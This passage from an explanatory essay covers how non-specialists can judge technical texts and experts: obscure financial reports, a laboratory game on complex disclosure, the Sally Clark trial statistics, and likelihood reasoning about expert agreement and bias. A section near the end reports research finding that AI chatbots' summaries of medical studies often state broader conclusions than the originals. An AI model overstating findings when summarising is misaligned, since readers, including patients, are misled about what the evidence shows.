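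Later research supports each side in part. Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*, studied companies that had probably adjusted their accounts to beat the previous year's profit. These companies were reporting an improvement, which should have been easy to explain, yet the sections in which managers discussed the results were more complex. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomfield's explanation and suggests that some managers do have something to hide.

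But bad news can be reported less clearly than good news without anyone obscuring it. In an experiment described in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018), experienced managers wrote less readable reports of bad news than of good news only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Even then, the difference came mainly from extra effort to make the good news clear. A reader who sees only the bad-news report may mistake ordinary business prose for an attempt to hide something.

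Complex language can also carry information. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) studied companies' quarterly earnings calls and separated complexity that obscures from complexity that comes with technical detail. The two have opposite effects on how evenly information is spread among investors, so a single readability score combines things that a reader would want to distinguish.

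Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that companies with very good news also write complex reports. They sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved on their announcement. Reports were more complex in the best and worst groups than in the middle, though Fog scores again differed by a fraction of a point.

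Their explanation is a mathematical model with expert and inexpert investors. A manager with very good news adds technical detail so that the experts can see how good it is, while a manager with very bad news adds irrelevant detail to hide it. Managers with middling news write simply. Only the experts can tell the two kinds of complex report apart. In one version of the model, complex reports contain good news so often that the share price rises on average when a company issues one.

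### An experiment where clarity was free

In real companies, it is hard to know how clear a report could have been. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) removed this difficulty with a laboratory game. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to another player, the receiver. The sender could show the number itself or have a computer break it into up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

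In theory, senders in this game shouldn't benefit from complexity. A sender with a 10 should show it plainly. Receivers will then know that a complex report means 9 or less, so a sender with a 9 should show it plainly too. The same reasoning applies to every lower number except 1, where the sender has nothing to gain from a simple report.

The 294 players didn't behave like this, even though they played 30 rounds, took both roles and learned the answer after each round. Senders used more than five numbers over half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, they used 15 or more numbers in over 72% of cases, and most chose the maximum of 20. When it was 9 or 10, over 72% used five or fewer.

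Receivers guessed too high when reports were complex. For reports of 16 to 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.6 but the guesses averaged 4.2. Part of this error was unavoidable, because anyone who gets the sum wrong when the secret number is 1 can only guess too high. But receivers also guessed slightly too high when reports were long and the secret number was in the middle of the range.

When Jin and colleagues asked the players afterwards what the average secret number had been in these long reports, the answers averaged 2.5, and only 12.6% of players overestimated the true average. So the players knew that complexity was a bad sign, and even thought it was worse than it was, but they didn't apply this when guessing the secret numbers.

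Jin and colleagues think that overconfidence explains more of the error. A player who hurriedly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom write long reports, but a player who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7. Of the 160 players who took a test of similar sums, about a third overestimated their scores. Jin and colleagues could predict the guesses much better by assuming this kind of overconfidence than by assuming that some players didn't see complexity as a bad sign.

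A person reading the small print of a loan agreement may make the same mistake. She knows that lenders sometimes hide charges there, but she thinks she has understood this agreement and so doesn't worry. The experiment only involved addition, though, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence works the same way with difficult language. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports a related experiment on vague reports, in which senders profited by fooling receivers who failed to think about why a report was vague.

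Real investors may be warier. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good* describes an experiment in which Scott Asay and his colleagues gave 203 stock traders financial information about an invented chain of sports shops, in versions that were easier or harder to read. According to the American Accounting Association (2017), the results suggest that companies that use unclear writing to hide poor performance will drive investors to rely more on other sources. Relying more on other sources is a sensible response to an obscure text, whether or not its author has anything to hide.

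### How far to lower your trust

Suppose that 20% of the claims in some field are false, and that authors write 60% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones obscurely. Out of 100 claims:

| | Obscure | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| True | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Of the 52 obscure claims, 12 are false, so learning that a claim is obscure raises the chance that it is false from 20% to about 23%, while learning that it is clear lowers the chance to about 17%. A reader who rejected every obscure claim would avoid 12 false claims but also reject 40 true ones, and the 8 false claims that are clear would remain.

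These figures are invented, but the rates are close to those at which Markowitz and Hancock's model flagged fraudulent and unretracted papers. Their rates would raise the chance from 20% to about 25%, though a fraudulent paper's conclusion may still be true.

If you can't follow thirty pages of argument for a claim, your confidence in it should stay roughly where it was before you started reading, neither raised by the argument nor lowered by its obscurity. What you learn from the author's reputation or from other people can still change it. So the reader in Alexander's dilemma doesn't have to choose between accepting the mathematics and dismissing it.

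### When obscurity should count for more

Obscurity is weak evidence in the table because honest authors are obscure so often. They may be writing for specialists or about something difficult, or they may be poor writers. If only 15% of the true claims had been obscure, there would have been 12 obscure true claims and 12 obscure false ones. An obscure claim would then have had a 50% chance of being false, even though false claims were obscure no more often than before.

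Honest authors who want to be understood are rarely obscure when they could easily be clear. So obscurity should count more against a claim when the writer could easily have been clear, especially if the writer also gains from not being checked. Jin and colleagues' game met both conditions. Senders with a 1 or 2 used long reports about seven times as often as senders with high numbers, which makes a long report far stronger evidence than anything in the studies of fraud or company reports.

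Li's results also suggest that incentives matter, since the link between foggy reports and short-lived profits was stronger in companies whose managers held more unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from a high share price. The link between low profits and foggy writing was more than three times as strong in the section where managers discuss the results as in the report as a whole. Managers can choose their words more freely there than in the notes to the accounts, but they also have to explain there what went wrong, so Bloomfield's explanation could account for the stronger link too.

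A proof in a mathematics journal meets neither condition. Its author may have no simpler way to write it, and wants other mathematicians to check it. A pension company explaining its charges to the public usually meets both. It could state in one sentence what a typical saver will pay each year, and it may keep more customers if they never work out the figure.

A non-specialist often can't tell how simply someone could have explained a subject, but the same author's other writing can help. If an insurance brochure describes the benefits in short, plain sentences and the exclusions in long, tangled ones, the writer clearly knows how to write for the public. Exclusions may be harder to explain than benefits, so the difference doesn't prove that the insurer is hiding anything. But it gives you more reason to distrust your reading of the exclusions than if the whole brochure were equally hard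 to read.

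## Questioning a text you only partly understand

If you distrust your own reading of an insurance brochure or a statistical critique, you can still question it. Parts of most technical arguments are exoteric, such as what they conclude and whom the conclusion covers. A sensible order is:

1. State the conclusion in ordinary words.
2. Find the step that joins the technical part to the conclusion.
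3. Ask what you would expect to observe if the conclusion were false.
4. Explain the argument yourself, without its technical terms.
5. Ask the author about whatever you couldn't explain.

The early steps take a few minutes and need only the text, while the last depends on someone replying.

### The conclusion and the step before it

Suppose the article about the food additive reports that "subchronic administration at 500 mg/kg elevated serum creatinine in rats". In ordinary words, rats that ate a very large amount of the additive every day for weeks had more of a waste product in their blood, a possible sign that their kidneys were working less well. The article then concludes that the additive damages people's kidneys.

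The argument goes from rats on a huge dose to people on an ordinary one. The rats' dose would be 35 grams a day for a person weighing 70 kg. If people typically eat a tenth of a gram, the rats had 350 times as much for their weight. You can work this out without knowing any toxicology, and then ask why we should expect harm at a dose 350 times smaller. There may be a good answer, but the argument depends on it, and the blood chemistry you couldn't follow doesn't provide it.

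The same approach would have helped Diderot. Slate Star Codex suggests he should have ignored the algebra and asked why a definition of x would prove anything about God.

A plain restatement can also show that people disagree about a premise rather than the technical details. Alexander had found it hard to explain without arithmetic why an insurer should sometimes refuse to pay for treatment. A commenter on his post explained in one sentence that an insurer that never refuses will run out of money, and that more people will then go without care. Another commenter replied that many people would reject this because they think there would be plenty of money for health care if the rich wasted less of it. The disagreement is about whether the budget has to be limited, which arithmetic about treatments can't settle.

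Sometimes the joining step is technical. For example, when a physicist infers a new particle from a pattern in a detector, an outsider can't judge the inference, but at least knows which step they are taking on trust.

### What you would see if the claim were false

Some rats develop kidney trouble whatever they eat. If 12 of the 40 rats on the additive developed it, you need to know how many would have done so anyway. If 11 of 40 rats on an ordinary diet also developed it, the result is hardly evidence that the additive causes damage.

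The question can also produce a prediction that the author hasn't discussed. Alexander's post mentions research linking lead in petrol to crime. One commenter argued that if lead causes crime by damaging young children's brains, a ban should reduce crime only ten or twenty years later, and among young people first. A quick fall among people of all ages would point to another cause. The commenter seems to have relied partly on dates that Alexander had made up as an illustration, so the objection may fail. But the question was still a good one, and answering it requires only a record of when crime fell and who had been committing it.

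People don't ask such questions equally of every text. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, draw on a review of research on persuasion by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. He found that people do check what others tell them, but that one of their main checks is whether it fits what they already believe. *Non experts* also criticizes Goldman's account of how laypeople should choose between experts for assuming that laypeople are competent and unbiased. A reader who looks for weak steps only in unwelcome arguments will miss those in arguments they agree with. One remedy is to ask the same questions about an article that supports your own view.

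### Explaining the argument yourself

Trying to explain something is a good way to find out whether you can. Cruz and Lombrozo had shown in earlier experiments that jargon makes circular explanations more appealing, and they tested whether trying to explain reduces this effect. They asked 512 people to read and rate four circular explanations, two of which contained jargon. The participants then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and rated the originals again.

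At first, jargon made the circular explanations more satisfying by about 1.09 points on a 7-point scale. After people had written their own explanations, the difference shrank to about 0.54 points, because ratings of the versions with jargon fell by 0.42 and ratings of the plain versions rose by 0.13. People also noticed more gaps in the versions with jargon than they had before.

In a similar experiment, 1,026 people had to spend at least 30 seconds on a question about what they had read, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.54.

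Both exercises removed roughly half of the inflation in ratings, so a reader who tries them will probably still be too impressed by jargon. In the second experiment, only about half of the change came from lower ratings of the versions with jargon. The rest came from higher ratings of the plain versions, even though these were still empty. Ratings of complete explanations also fell by about 0.13 points, so the exercise can make a reader slightly harsher on good explanations. Neither experiment included people who rated everything twice without doing the exercise, so part of the change may come from rating a text again.

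The people who wrote explanations also predicted how good someone else would think their explanations were. Those who had read jargon expected to do better, but their expectations dropped by 0.42 points after they tried writing one. Most of them couldn't reproduce the jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo examined the explanations of 374 participants who had made a proper attempt, and only 22% of those written after reading jargon contained any.

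Another 421 people rated these explanations. They scored those that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those written from plain text. Explanations that dropped the jargon did not score detectably higher than those written from plain text. Jargon can therefore impress readers even when it reaches them through someone who doesn't understand it. Writers who kept the jargon were also more pleased with their work than those who dropped it.

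This is why the exercise should exclude technical terms. If you can say only that scented candles "change base excision repair", you have shown that you remember the phrase. To show that you understand the claim, you would need to explain what the candles do to the cell and why that would lead to cancer.

Writing an explanation also seems to improve people's judgement of how well they can explain something, though the evidence is weaker. Among those who lost the jargon, predictions made before writing barely correlated with the ratings others later gave (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Predictions made after writing had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. Cruz and Lombrozo hadn't planned this analysis. They had expected people to overestimate their explanations after reading jargon, but people underestimated them with or without it.

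### Asking the author

Trying to explain the text shows you which parts you can't explain, and you can ask the author about those. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants answered the follow-up question themselves, so the experiments provide no evidence about how authors reply or how far readers should trust the replies.

A question is most useful if you can judge the answer. If you ask the additive article's author how the compound affects the kidney, you may get another paragraph of biochemistry. You could instead ask how much the rats ate, how much a person eats, and whether anyone has tested a dose in between, which will get you figures you can compare. An author who replies with more technical terms may have misjudged what you know, so it is fair to ask once more for ordinary words.

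You can't conclude much if your question gets no reply, because busy people ignore strangers whether or not they are right. A reply counts only if it supplies the missing step, however clear or friendly it is.

### Routing around an objection

Sometimes a technical text argues against something you already believe, as Alexander found with Glymour's thirty pages on IQ. Alexander accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument and asked what would be left of his belief. He calls this routing around the objection.

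Alexander took Glymour to be arguing that adjusting for confounders doesn't always remove their effects. A confounder is something that affects both things a study compares. For example, poor families may live in decaying houses with more lead and also send their children to worse schools. Lead and low test scores would then go together even if lead were harmless. Researchers adjust for this by comparing families with similar incomes, but they may measure income badly or overlook another confounder.

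Alexander already distrusted such adjustments, so he could accept the point without following the proof. He then argued that the research on lead and IQ doesn't depend on any single adjusted comparison. The more lead children are exposed to, the lower their scores. Children's outcomes improved after states took lead out of petrol, which they did at different times. Babies exposed to lead in the womb have smaller heads, which bad schools can't explain. Each finding might have a confounder, but it would have to be a different one each time.

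Suppose you give a belief a 30% chance, and five independent findings each support it with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their combined ratio of 243 raises the chance to 99%. If a technical objection completely discredits one finding, the other four still raise the chance to 97%. But if it discredits all five, you are back at 30%. The tactic therefore depends on knowing how many of your reasons the objection affects, which you have to judge without understanding the objection very well.

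Alexander may have misjudged it. Ilya Shpitser, a Slate Star Codex commenter who had studied causal inference for more than a decade, said Glymour was making two criticisms of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and social outcomes. One was about confounders, as Alexander thought. The other was about "g", the single general ability that many psychologists think lies behind scores on different mental tests. Shpitser said the method behind g doesn't rule out other explanations of the scores, such as several separate abilities.

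Another commenter, Vilhelm S, thought Alexander had found the main argument after all. In Vilhelm S's view, Glymour raises the problem about g but then sets it aside, because raising people's intelligence could still improve their lives even if intelligence were several things. On this reading, the paragraph Alexander quoted as impossible to follow belongs to the part that Glymour says doesn't matter much. If so, Alexander was right about the conclusion, which didn't depend on the mathematics he had struggled with.

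If Shpitser was right, the evidence about lead addresses only half of the critique. He imagined combining a hospital patient's vital signs into a score called "hit points", as in fantasy games. Hitting people harder with a hammer would lower their scores more, but this wouldn't show that hit points were a real thing in the body. Vilhelm S replied that doctors already use scores like this. They test antidepressants by adding up answers to questions about mood, sleep and so on, and the total can show whether a drug works even if depression isn't one thing. Both points seem correct. Alexander's evidence supports the claim that IQ tests measure something useful, but it leaves open whether a single ability explains the scores.

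Alexander admits that the tactic can't defend a belief that is itself technical. If he had wanted to show that social scientists use regression correctly, he would have had to answer Glymour's statistical argument. The tactic also requires other evidence for the belief. Someone whose only evidence is the study under attack should become less sure.

### The Sally Clark trial

In November 1999 a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. The Court of Appeal's judgment in her second appeal, *Clark, R v* (2003), describes the paediatrician Roy Meadow's evidence about cot death, the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause.

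Meadow agreed that a family like the Clarks, with none of three known risk factors such as a smoker in the home, had a 1 in 8,543 chance of losing a baby to cot death. For two babies, he said, "you have to multiply". Squaring 8,543 gives about 73 million, so he put the chance of two cot deaths at 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National horse race four years running.

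A juror without statistical training could have asked why the probabilities should be multiplied. Multiplying gives the right answer only if one death doesn't make another more likely, the same assumption that went wrong with the mortgages. That assumption is reasonable for horse races in different years, but brothers share parents and a home, so whatever made the first baby vulnerable might also affect the second. The report Meadow was using warned that its figures left out other factors that run in families, but the jury saw only a table from it.

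One of the report's editors, Professor Berry, told the jury that simply squaring the figure was wrong. After the first appeal failed, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly. The method "would only be valid if SIDS cases arose independently within families", as Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* quotes it. (SIDS, or sudden infant death syndrome, is the medical name for cot death.)

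The jury could also have noticed that the figure didn't fit with what they knew about the help Clark received after Christopher's death. It came from a scheme for parents who had lost a baby to cot death. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the scheme would be wasted effort if a second cot death were a 1 in 73 million event.

The other question is how rare the alternative is. Two cot deaths in a family are very unusual, but so are two murders by a mother, and the jury had to compare them. Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* gives rough estimates:

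- the chance of a first cot death is 1 in 1,300, and of a second after that 1 in 100, which makes two cot deaths a 1 in 130,000 event;
- the chance that a baby is murdered is 1 in 650,000;
- the chance of two murdered babies in one family is 1 in 1.65 million.

Among 165 million families with two babies each, about 100 would have both babies murdered. If Meadow's figure were right, only about 2 would have two cot deaths, so nearly all the double deaths would be murders. With the estimates above, about 1,270 families would have two cot deaths, and only about 7% of the double deaths would be murders. Both questions matter, because comparing the two explanations doesn't help much if one of the figures is badly wrong.

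These estimates are for families in general, and the Clarks weren't typical. If we start from Meadow's own figure of 1 in 8,543 and assume a 1 in 100 chance of a second cot death, about 193 of the 165 million families would have two cot deaths, and about a third of the double deaths would be murders. The *Solicitors Journal* article itself puts the chance of cot deaths at 6 in 10. The answer depends heavily on the estimates, but none of these calculations comes close to 73 million to one.

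A juror could also have challenged Meadow by applying his method to murders. Squaring the 1 in 650,000 chance of one murder gives about 1 in 422 billion for two, which would make two cot deaths nearly 6,000 times as likely as two murders. Like Meadow's answer, this one wrongly treats the two deaths as independent, since a mother who has killed one child is more likely than others to kill again.

Treating 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The judges in her first appeal recognised the fallacy and called the figure "merely a distraction", but they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming and upheld the convictions.

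Neither question would have revealed the main reason the court freed Clark in 2003, which was that the original jury had never heard about some test results. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had sent samples from Harry's body to a laboratory, which found bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spinal cord. At the second appeal, one expert thought that an infection had probably killed him, but another disagreed.

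The jurors had asked a good follow-up question, which was whether there were blood tests for Harry, as there were for Christopher. Williams returned to the witness box and said that he could find no record of anyone chemically analysing a sample. The Court of Appeal found that his answers were accurate and that he honestly believed Clark was guilty. But he didn't mention the bacteria, and that would have been much harder to avoid if the jurors had asked a broader question, such as whether any test on Harry had given an unusual result.

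### When a text is too easy

Meadow's comparison with the Grand National was easy to understand, and the appeal judges suspected that it had influenced the jury. A text that is easy to understand can mislead readers because it gives them no reason to question it.

In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012) and later studies, the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave laypeople easier and harder versions of scientific arguments. Readers of the easier versions tended to agree more with the claims. According to Cruz and Lombrozo's summary of this research, they also tended to be more confident in their own understanding and less willing to defer to experts.

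You can understand a claim without being able to check it, as the eclipse prediction showed. Explaining the argument yourself therefore offers little protection here, because you will succeed even if the argument is false.

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody can investigate everything, people need some sign that they have thought about a question for long enough, and the feeling that everything has become clear is a natural one to use. That feeling often comes with real understanding, but someone who wants you to stop asking questions can also produce it on purpose, for example with a conspiracy theory that explains every puzzling event. A simple score can have the same effect without anybody intending it. A parent who sees that one school has 81 points and another 74 may feel no need to ask what the points measure. Nguyen advises being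 suspicious of ideas that make everything clear with very little effort.

Readers can now get an easy version of almost any paper by asking an AI chatbot to summarise it. That seems an ideal way to state a conclusion in ordinary words, but the summary may state a broader conclusion than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of these things:

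- applied to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people it held for;
- used the present tense, where a past tense would have limited it to the people in the study;
- recommended that people do something.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An AI summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added that the drug was safe.

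Of 100 medical abstracts (the short summaries that researchers write for their own papers), 20 had generalised conclusions. The AI summaries of the same abstracts had more, and for some models a request to avoid inaccuracies made things worse:

| Model | Generalised conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
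| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The Claude models' summaries didn't differ reliably from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

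The study measured wording and didn't check whether the broader conclusions were false. Many may be true, and "the drug works" is how most people would report a successful trial. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), asked people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate one-sentence conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". It didn't test summaries. One 5-point scale measured how widely such statements apply. Compared with laypeople's ratings, psychologists' were about 0.3 points lower, biomedical researchers' about 0.5 lower, ChatGPT-5's about 0.25 higher and DeepSeek's about 0.5 higher. Both models also rated the statements more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

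The participants also chose the best way to report a single positive result. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that the treatment is effective", and only 6% chose "the treatment is effective". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices usually matched the people's.

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may mean something narrower than what a layperson understands, so a conclusion can become broader even if nobody changes a word. When you or a chatbot restates a conclusion, it helps to check the original for who took part, how long the study lasted and what the researchers compared the treatment with. These details are usually in the abstract, and you can often find them without understanding the rest.

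### What a failed question tells you

A commenter on Slate Star Codex who was good at mathematics and used statistics at work had never heard of a "vanishing tetrad", a term in the paragraph that Alexander couldn't understand. The commenter suspected that Glymour didn't know what it meant either and was "generating a cloud of squid ink". Someone replied that the term has a precise meaning and that Glymour helped found the modern theory of causation. The commenter thanked them and backed down.

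The commenter's unfamiliarity with the term reflected a gap in the commenter's knowledge, just as failing Cohen's test usually reflects a gap in the reader's. Similarly, if you can't explain an argument or find the step that leads to its conclusion, you have learned mainly that you don't understand it.

Being able to say what is wrong with a text is different from failing to understand it. A juror who objected that brothers share genes and a home was applying something the juror knew to be true to a step in the argument that anyone could see, not admitting to not understanding statistics.

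Suppose that 20 of 100 technical arguments are unsound. You try to explain each one and fail with 18 of the unsound arguments and 64 of the 80 sound ones. An argument you can't explain then has a 22% chance of being unsound, hardly more than the 20% for all 100 arguments. Suppose you also find what looks like a definite mistake in 5 of the unsound arguments, and in 2 of the sound ones because you misread them. An argument with an apparent mistake then has a 71% chance of being unsound. That is a good reason to doubt it, but you misread two of the seven, so it is still worth showing your objection to someone who knows the field.

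The other 93 arguments include 15 unsound ones in which you noticed nothing wrong, so an argument in this group still has a 16% chance of being unsound, down from 20%. An outsider can catch some bad arguments by asking questions, but finding no fault is fairly weak evidence that an argument is sound.

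## Judging the author and the field

When you can't tell from an argument whether it is sound, you can look at who is making it. Goldman considers a non-specialist who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence about them:

- their arguments, and how each copes with the other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what qualified people think of them, including their degrees and licences;
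- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Guerrero warns that competence and sincerity are separate questions. A surgeon's qualifications are good evidence that she knows her subject, but not that she is being honest about why your operation went badly.

### How the experts argue

Goldman notes that an expert who rebuts every point in a debate probably knows more than a rival who can't. A quick, smooth answer might also mean that the expert has already thought about the objection, but fluency is easy to fake. Guerrero points out that a coach can train a witness to reply confidently to every objection, even those the witness can't really answer, because the audience can't judge the content. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks a witness's manner is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay well for a convincing manner, as they do in court.

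Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a narrower test, which is whether someone keeps repeating a claim after an opponent has answered it. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. If the man just repeats his claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't responded.

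He could instead say that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. That reply is false but of the right kind, and the listener would need other evidence to reject it. Passing Anderson's test is therefore only weak evidence for a speaker, since any well-prepared speaker will pass, though failing it does count against them.

### Counting heads

Goldman argues that agreement among more experts is not always more evidence for a claim. If ten toxicologists think an additive is harmful and one thinks it is safe, the ten might be a guru and nine followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they have the same opinions, but asking them as well as him adds no evidence. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same person.

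Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out when a second expert's agreement does add weight:

weight of the second expert's agreement = (probability that she agrees with the first expert if he is right) ÷ (probability that she agrees with him if he is wrong)

A devoted follower always agrees with the author, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her agreement is no evidence that he is right. The same is true if she agrees 80% of the time but is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement is evidence only if she is less likely to agree when he is wrong.

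Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each expert is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. One expert's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. Now suppose a critical colleague hears the expert's reasons and accepts 90% of the claims the expert is right about and 50% of those the expert is wrong about.

| Who endorses the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
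|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2.3 | 70% |
| One expert and two followers | 2.3 | 70% |
| One expert and a critical colleague | 4.2 | 81% |
| Three independent experts | 12.7 | 93% |

A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If a guru and ten followers endorse the claim and two independent experts reject it, the chance that it is true is only 30%.

Experts are seldom completely independent of one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could assume they are unless we have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. But he thinks partial independence is common in science, since scientists run separate experiments and criticise one another's work.

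Anderson recommends finding out what researchers in a field think from surveys of its published papers, surveys of the researchers themselves and reports by scientific academies. If these show no consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement. She found all three for climate change through Wikipedia. In one survey of papers, 75% endorsed or assumed the view that humans are warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

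A campaign can fake a large number of supporters. The Oregon Petition, which rejects the consensus on global warming, claimed 31,072 signatures by 2008, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, and found only one active researcher and six people who said they wouldn't sign again. The organisers had also sent out a report designed to look like an article from a leading scientific journal, with a false volume number and publication date.

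### Credentials and appraisals

Goldman treats a qualification as another form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so a degree is only as trustworthy as the field that awards it. For example, a diploma in astrology is evidence that other astrologers approve of the holder. Goldman also mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their many credentials suggested.

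If the field is sound, Anderson thinks a non-specialist can rank almost anyone who speaks about it. Her ranking, from lowest to highest, is roughly:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree;
3. scientists with doctorates in other fields;
4. outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the field's statistics;
5. scientists with doctorates in the field;
6. researchers who regularly publish in it;
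7. researchers whose findings others in the field build on;
8. the field's leaders.

She would give much more weight to the last three groups than to the rest. You can usually tell which group someone belongs to by looking up their degrees, publications and prizes.

Guerrero describes several ways to fake or stretch a credential. People can set up sham institutions, and some professional ratings are open to anyone who pays. Industries have created their own "peer-reviewed" journals. Someone with a real qualification in one subject may also use it to speak about another that outsiders can't distinguish from the first. Even honest professional bodies are often slow to expel members who fall below their standards. Guerrero regards credentials as a minimum for most kinds of expertise, so lacking them is more informative than having them.

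### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks that if you know only that one of two experts has a reason to mislead you and the other doesn't, you should trust the one who doesn't. An expert with such a reason may mislead you without lying. An expert witness who usually appears for defendants may sincerely come to see cases as defendants do, because her income depends on being useful to them.

Goldman's evidence is a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may have arisen because companies chose to fund analyses of drugs they expected to do well. Even then, a reader who saw only the companies' analyses would get too favourable an impression of new drugs.

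A person's interest in a conclusion should change how much weight you give their opinion, and the change depends on whether the opinion favors that interest. Suppose an independent reviewer recommends 90% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones, while a reviewer paid by the manufacturer recommends 99% of good drugs and 80% of bad ones. The independent reviewer's recommendation is stronger evidence that a drug is good, because that reviewer is 3 times as likely to recommend a good drug as a bad one, and the paid reviewer only about 1.2 times. But the paid reviewer's rejection is stronger evidence that a drug is bad, because that reviewer is 20 times as likely to reject a bad drug as a good one, and the independent reviewer only 7 times.

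Financial interests are often easy to discover, but Guerrero thinks disclosing them has limited value. Nearly all experts want something, such as a grant or a reputation, and telling a buyer that a car dealer wants to sell cars doesn't help much. It is sometimes better to make the expert's interests match yours, for example by paying a lawyer only if you win. In one of Guerrero's examples, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000 were on a flight when that year began. Such arrangements can backfire if they reward the wrong thing. For instance, executives whose pay depends on the share price may commit fraud to raise it.

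An entire field can also share a bias. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Asking a second researcher in the field would then help little, because she would have the same reason to exaggerate.

### Fisher on smoking

R. A. Fisher was a real expert, but the tobacco industry was paying him while he attacked the evidence on smoking. He argued that cancer researchers had not done the statistical work needed to prove causation. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines a biologist of the time who has many good studies linking smoking to lung cancer but backs down after being "pummeled by this statistical genius".

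If the biologist had judged by debating skill, Fisher would have won. His credentials in statistics could hardly have been better, but a statistician commenting on cancer research would fall in the middle of Anderson's ranking, below people who study the disease.

The payment doesn't show that Fisher was insincere, but a paid opinion can be weak evidence even if the money changed nobody's mind. Suppose 95 out of 100 statisticians accept the evidence on smoking and 5 honestly doubt it. A tobacco company can hire one of the 5 and publicise what he already thinks. A reader who hears only from him learns that the company could find a doubter, which it could probably have done whether or not smoking was harmful.

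The payment doesn't refute Fisher's arguments either. He was right that a correlation can have other causes, and the biologist should have asked what else could explain the link and whether anyone had tested it. But the biologist could safely have discounted Fisher's verdict.

A reader who had never heard of chi-square could also have questioned some of the details. According to an account that Alexander quotes, Fisher used a chi-square analysis, which compares observed numbers with expected ones, to suggest that 45 lives could have been saved if the cancer patients had inhaled. Taken literally, this means inhaling smoke protects people from lung cancer. The reader could have asked whether Fisher believed that or was trying to show that something was wrong with the figures.

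### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a non-specialist's best evidence for judging an expert. They depend on exoteric predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, which anyone can check when the time comes. To build a record, you write down an expert's predictions and their deadlines before you know the outcomes, then count the successes.

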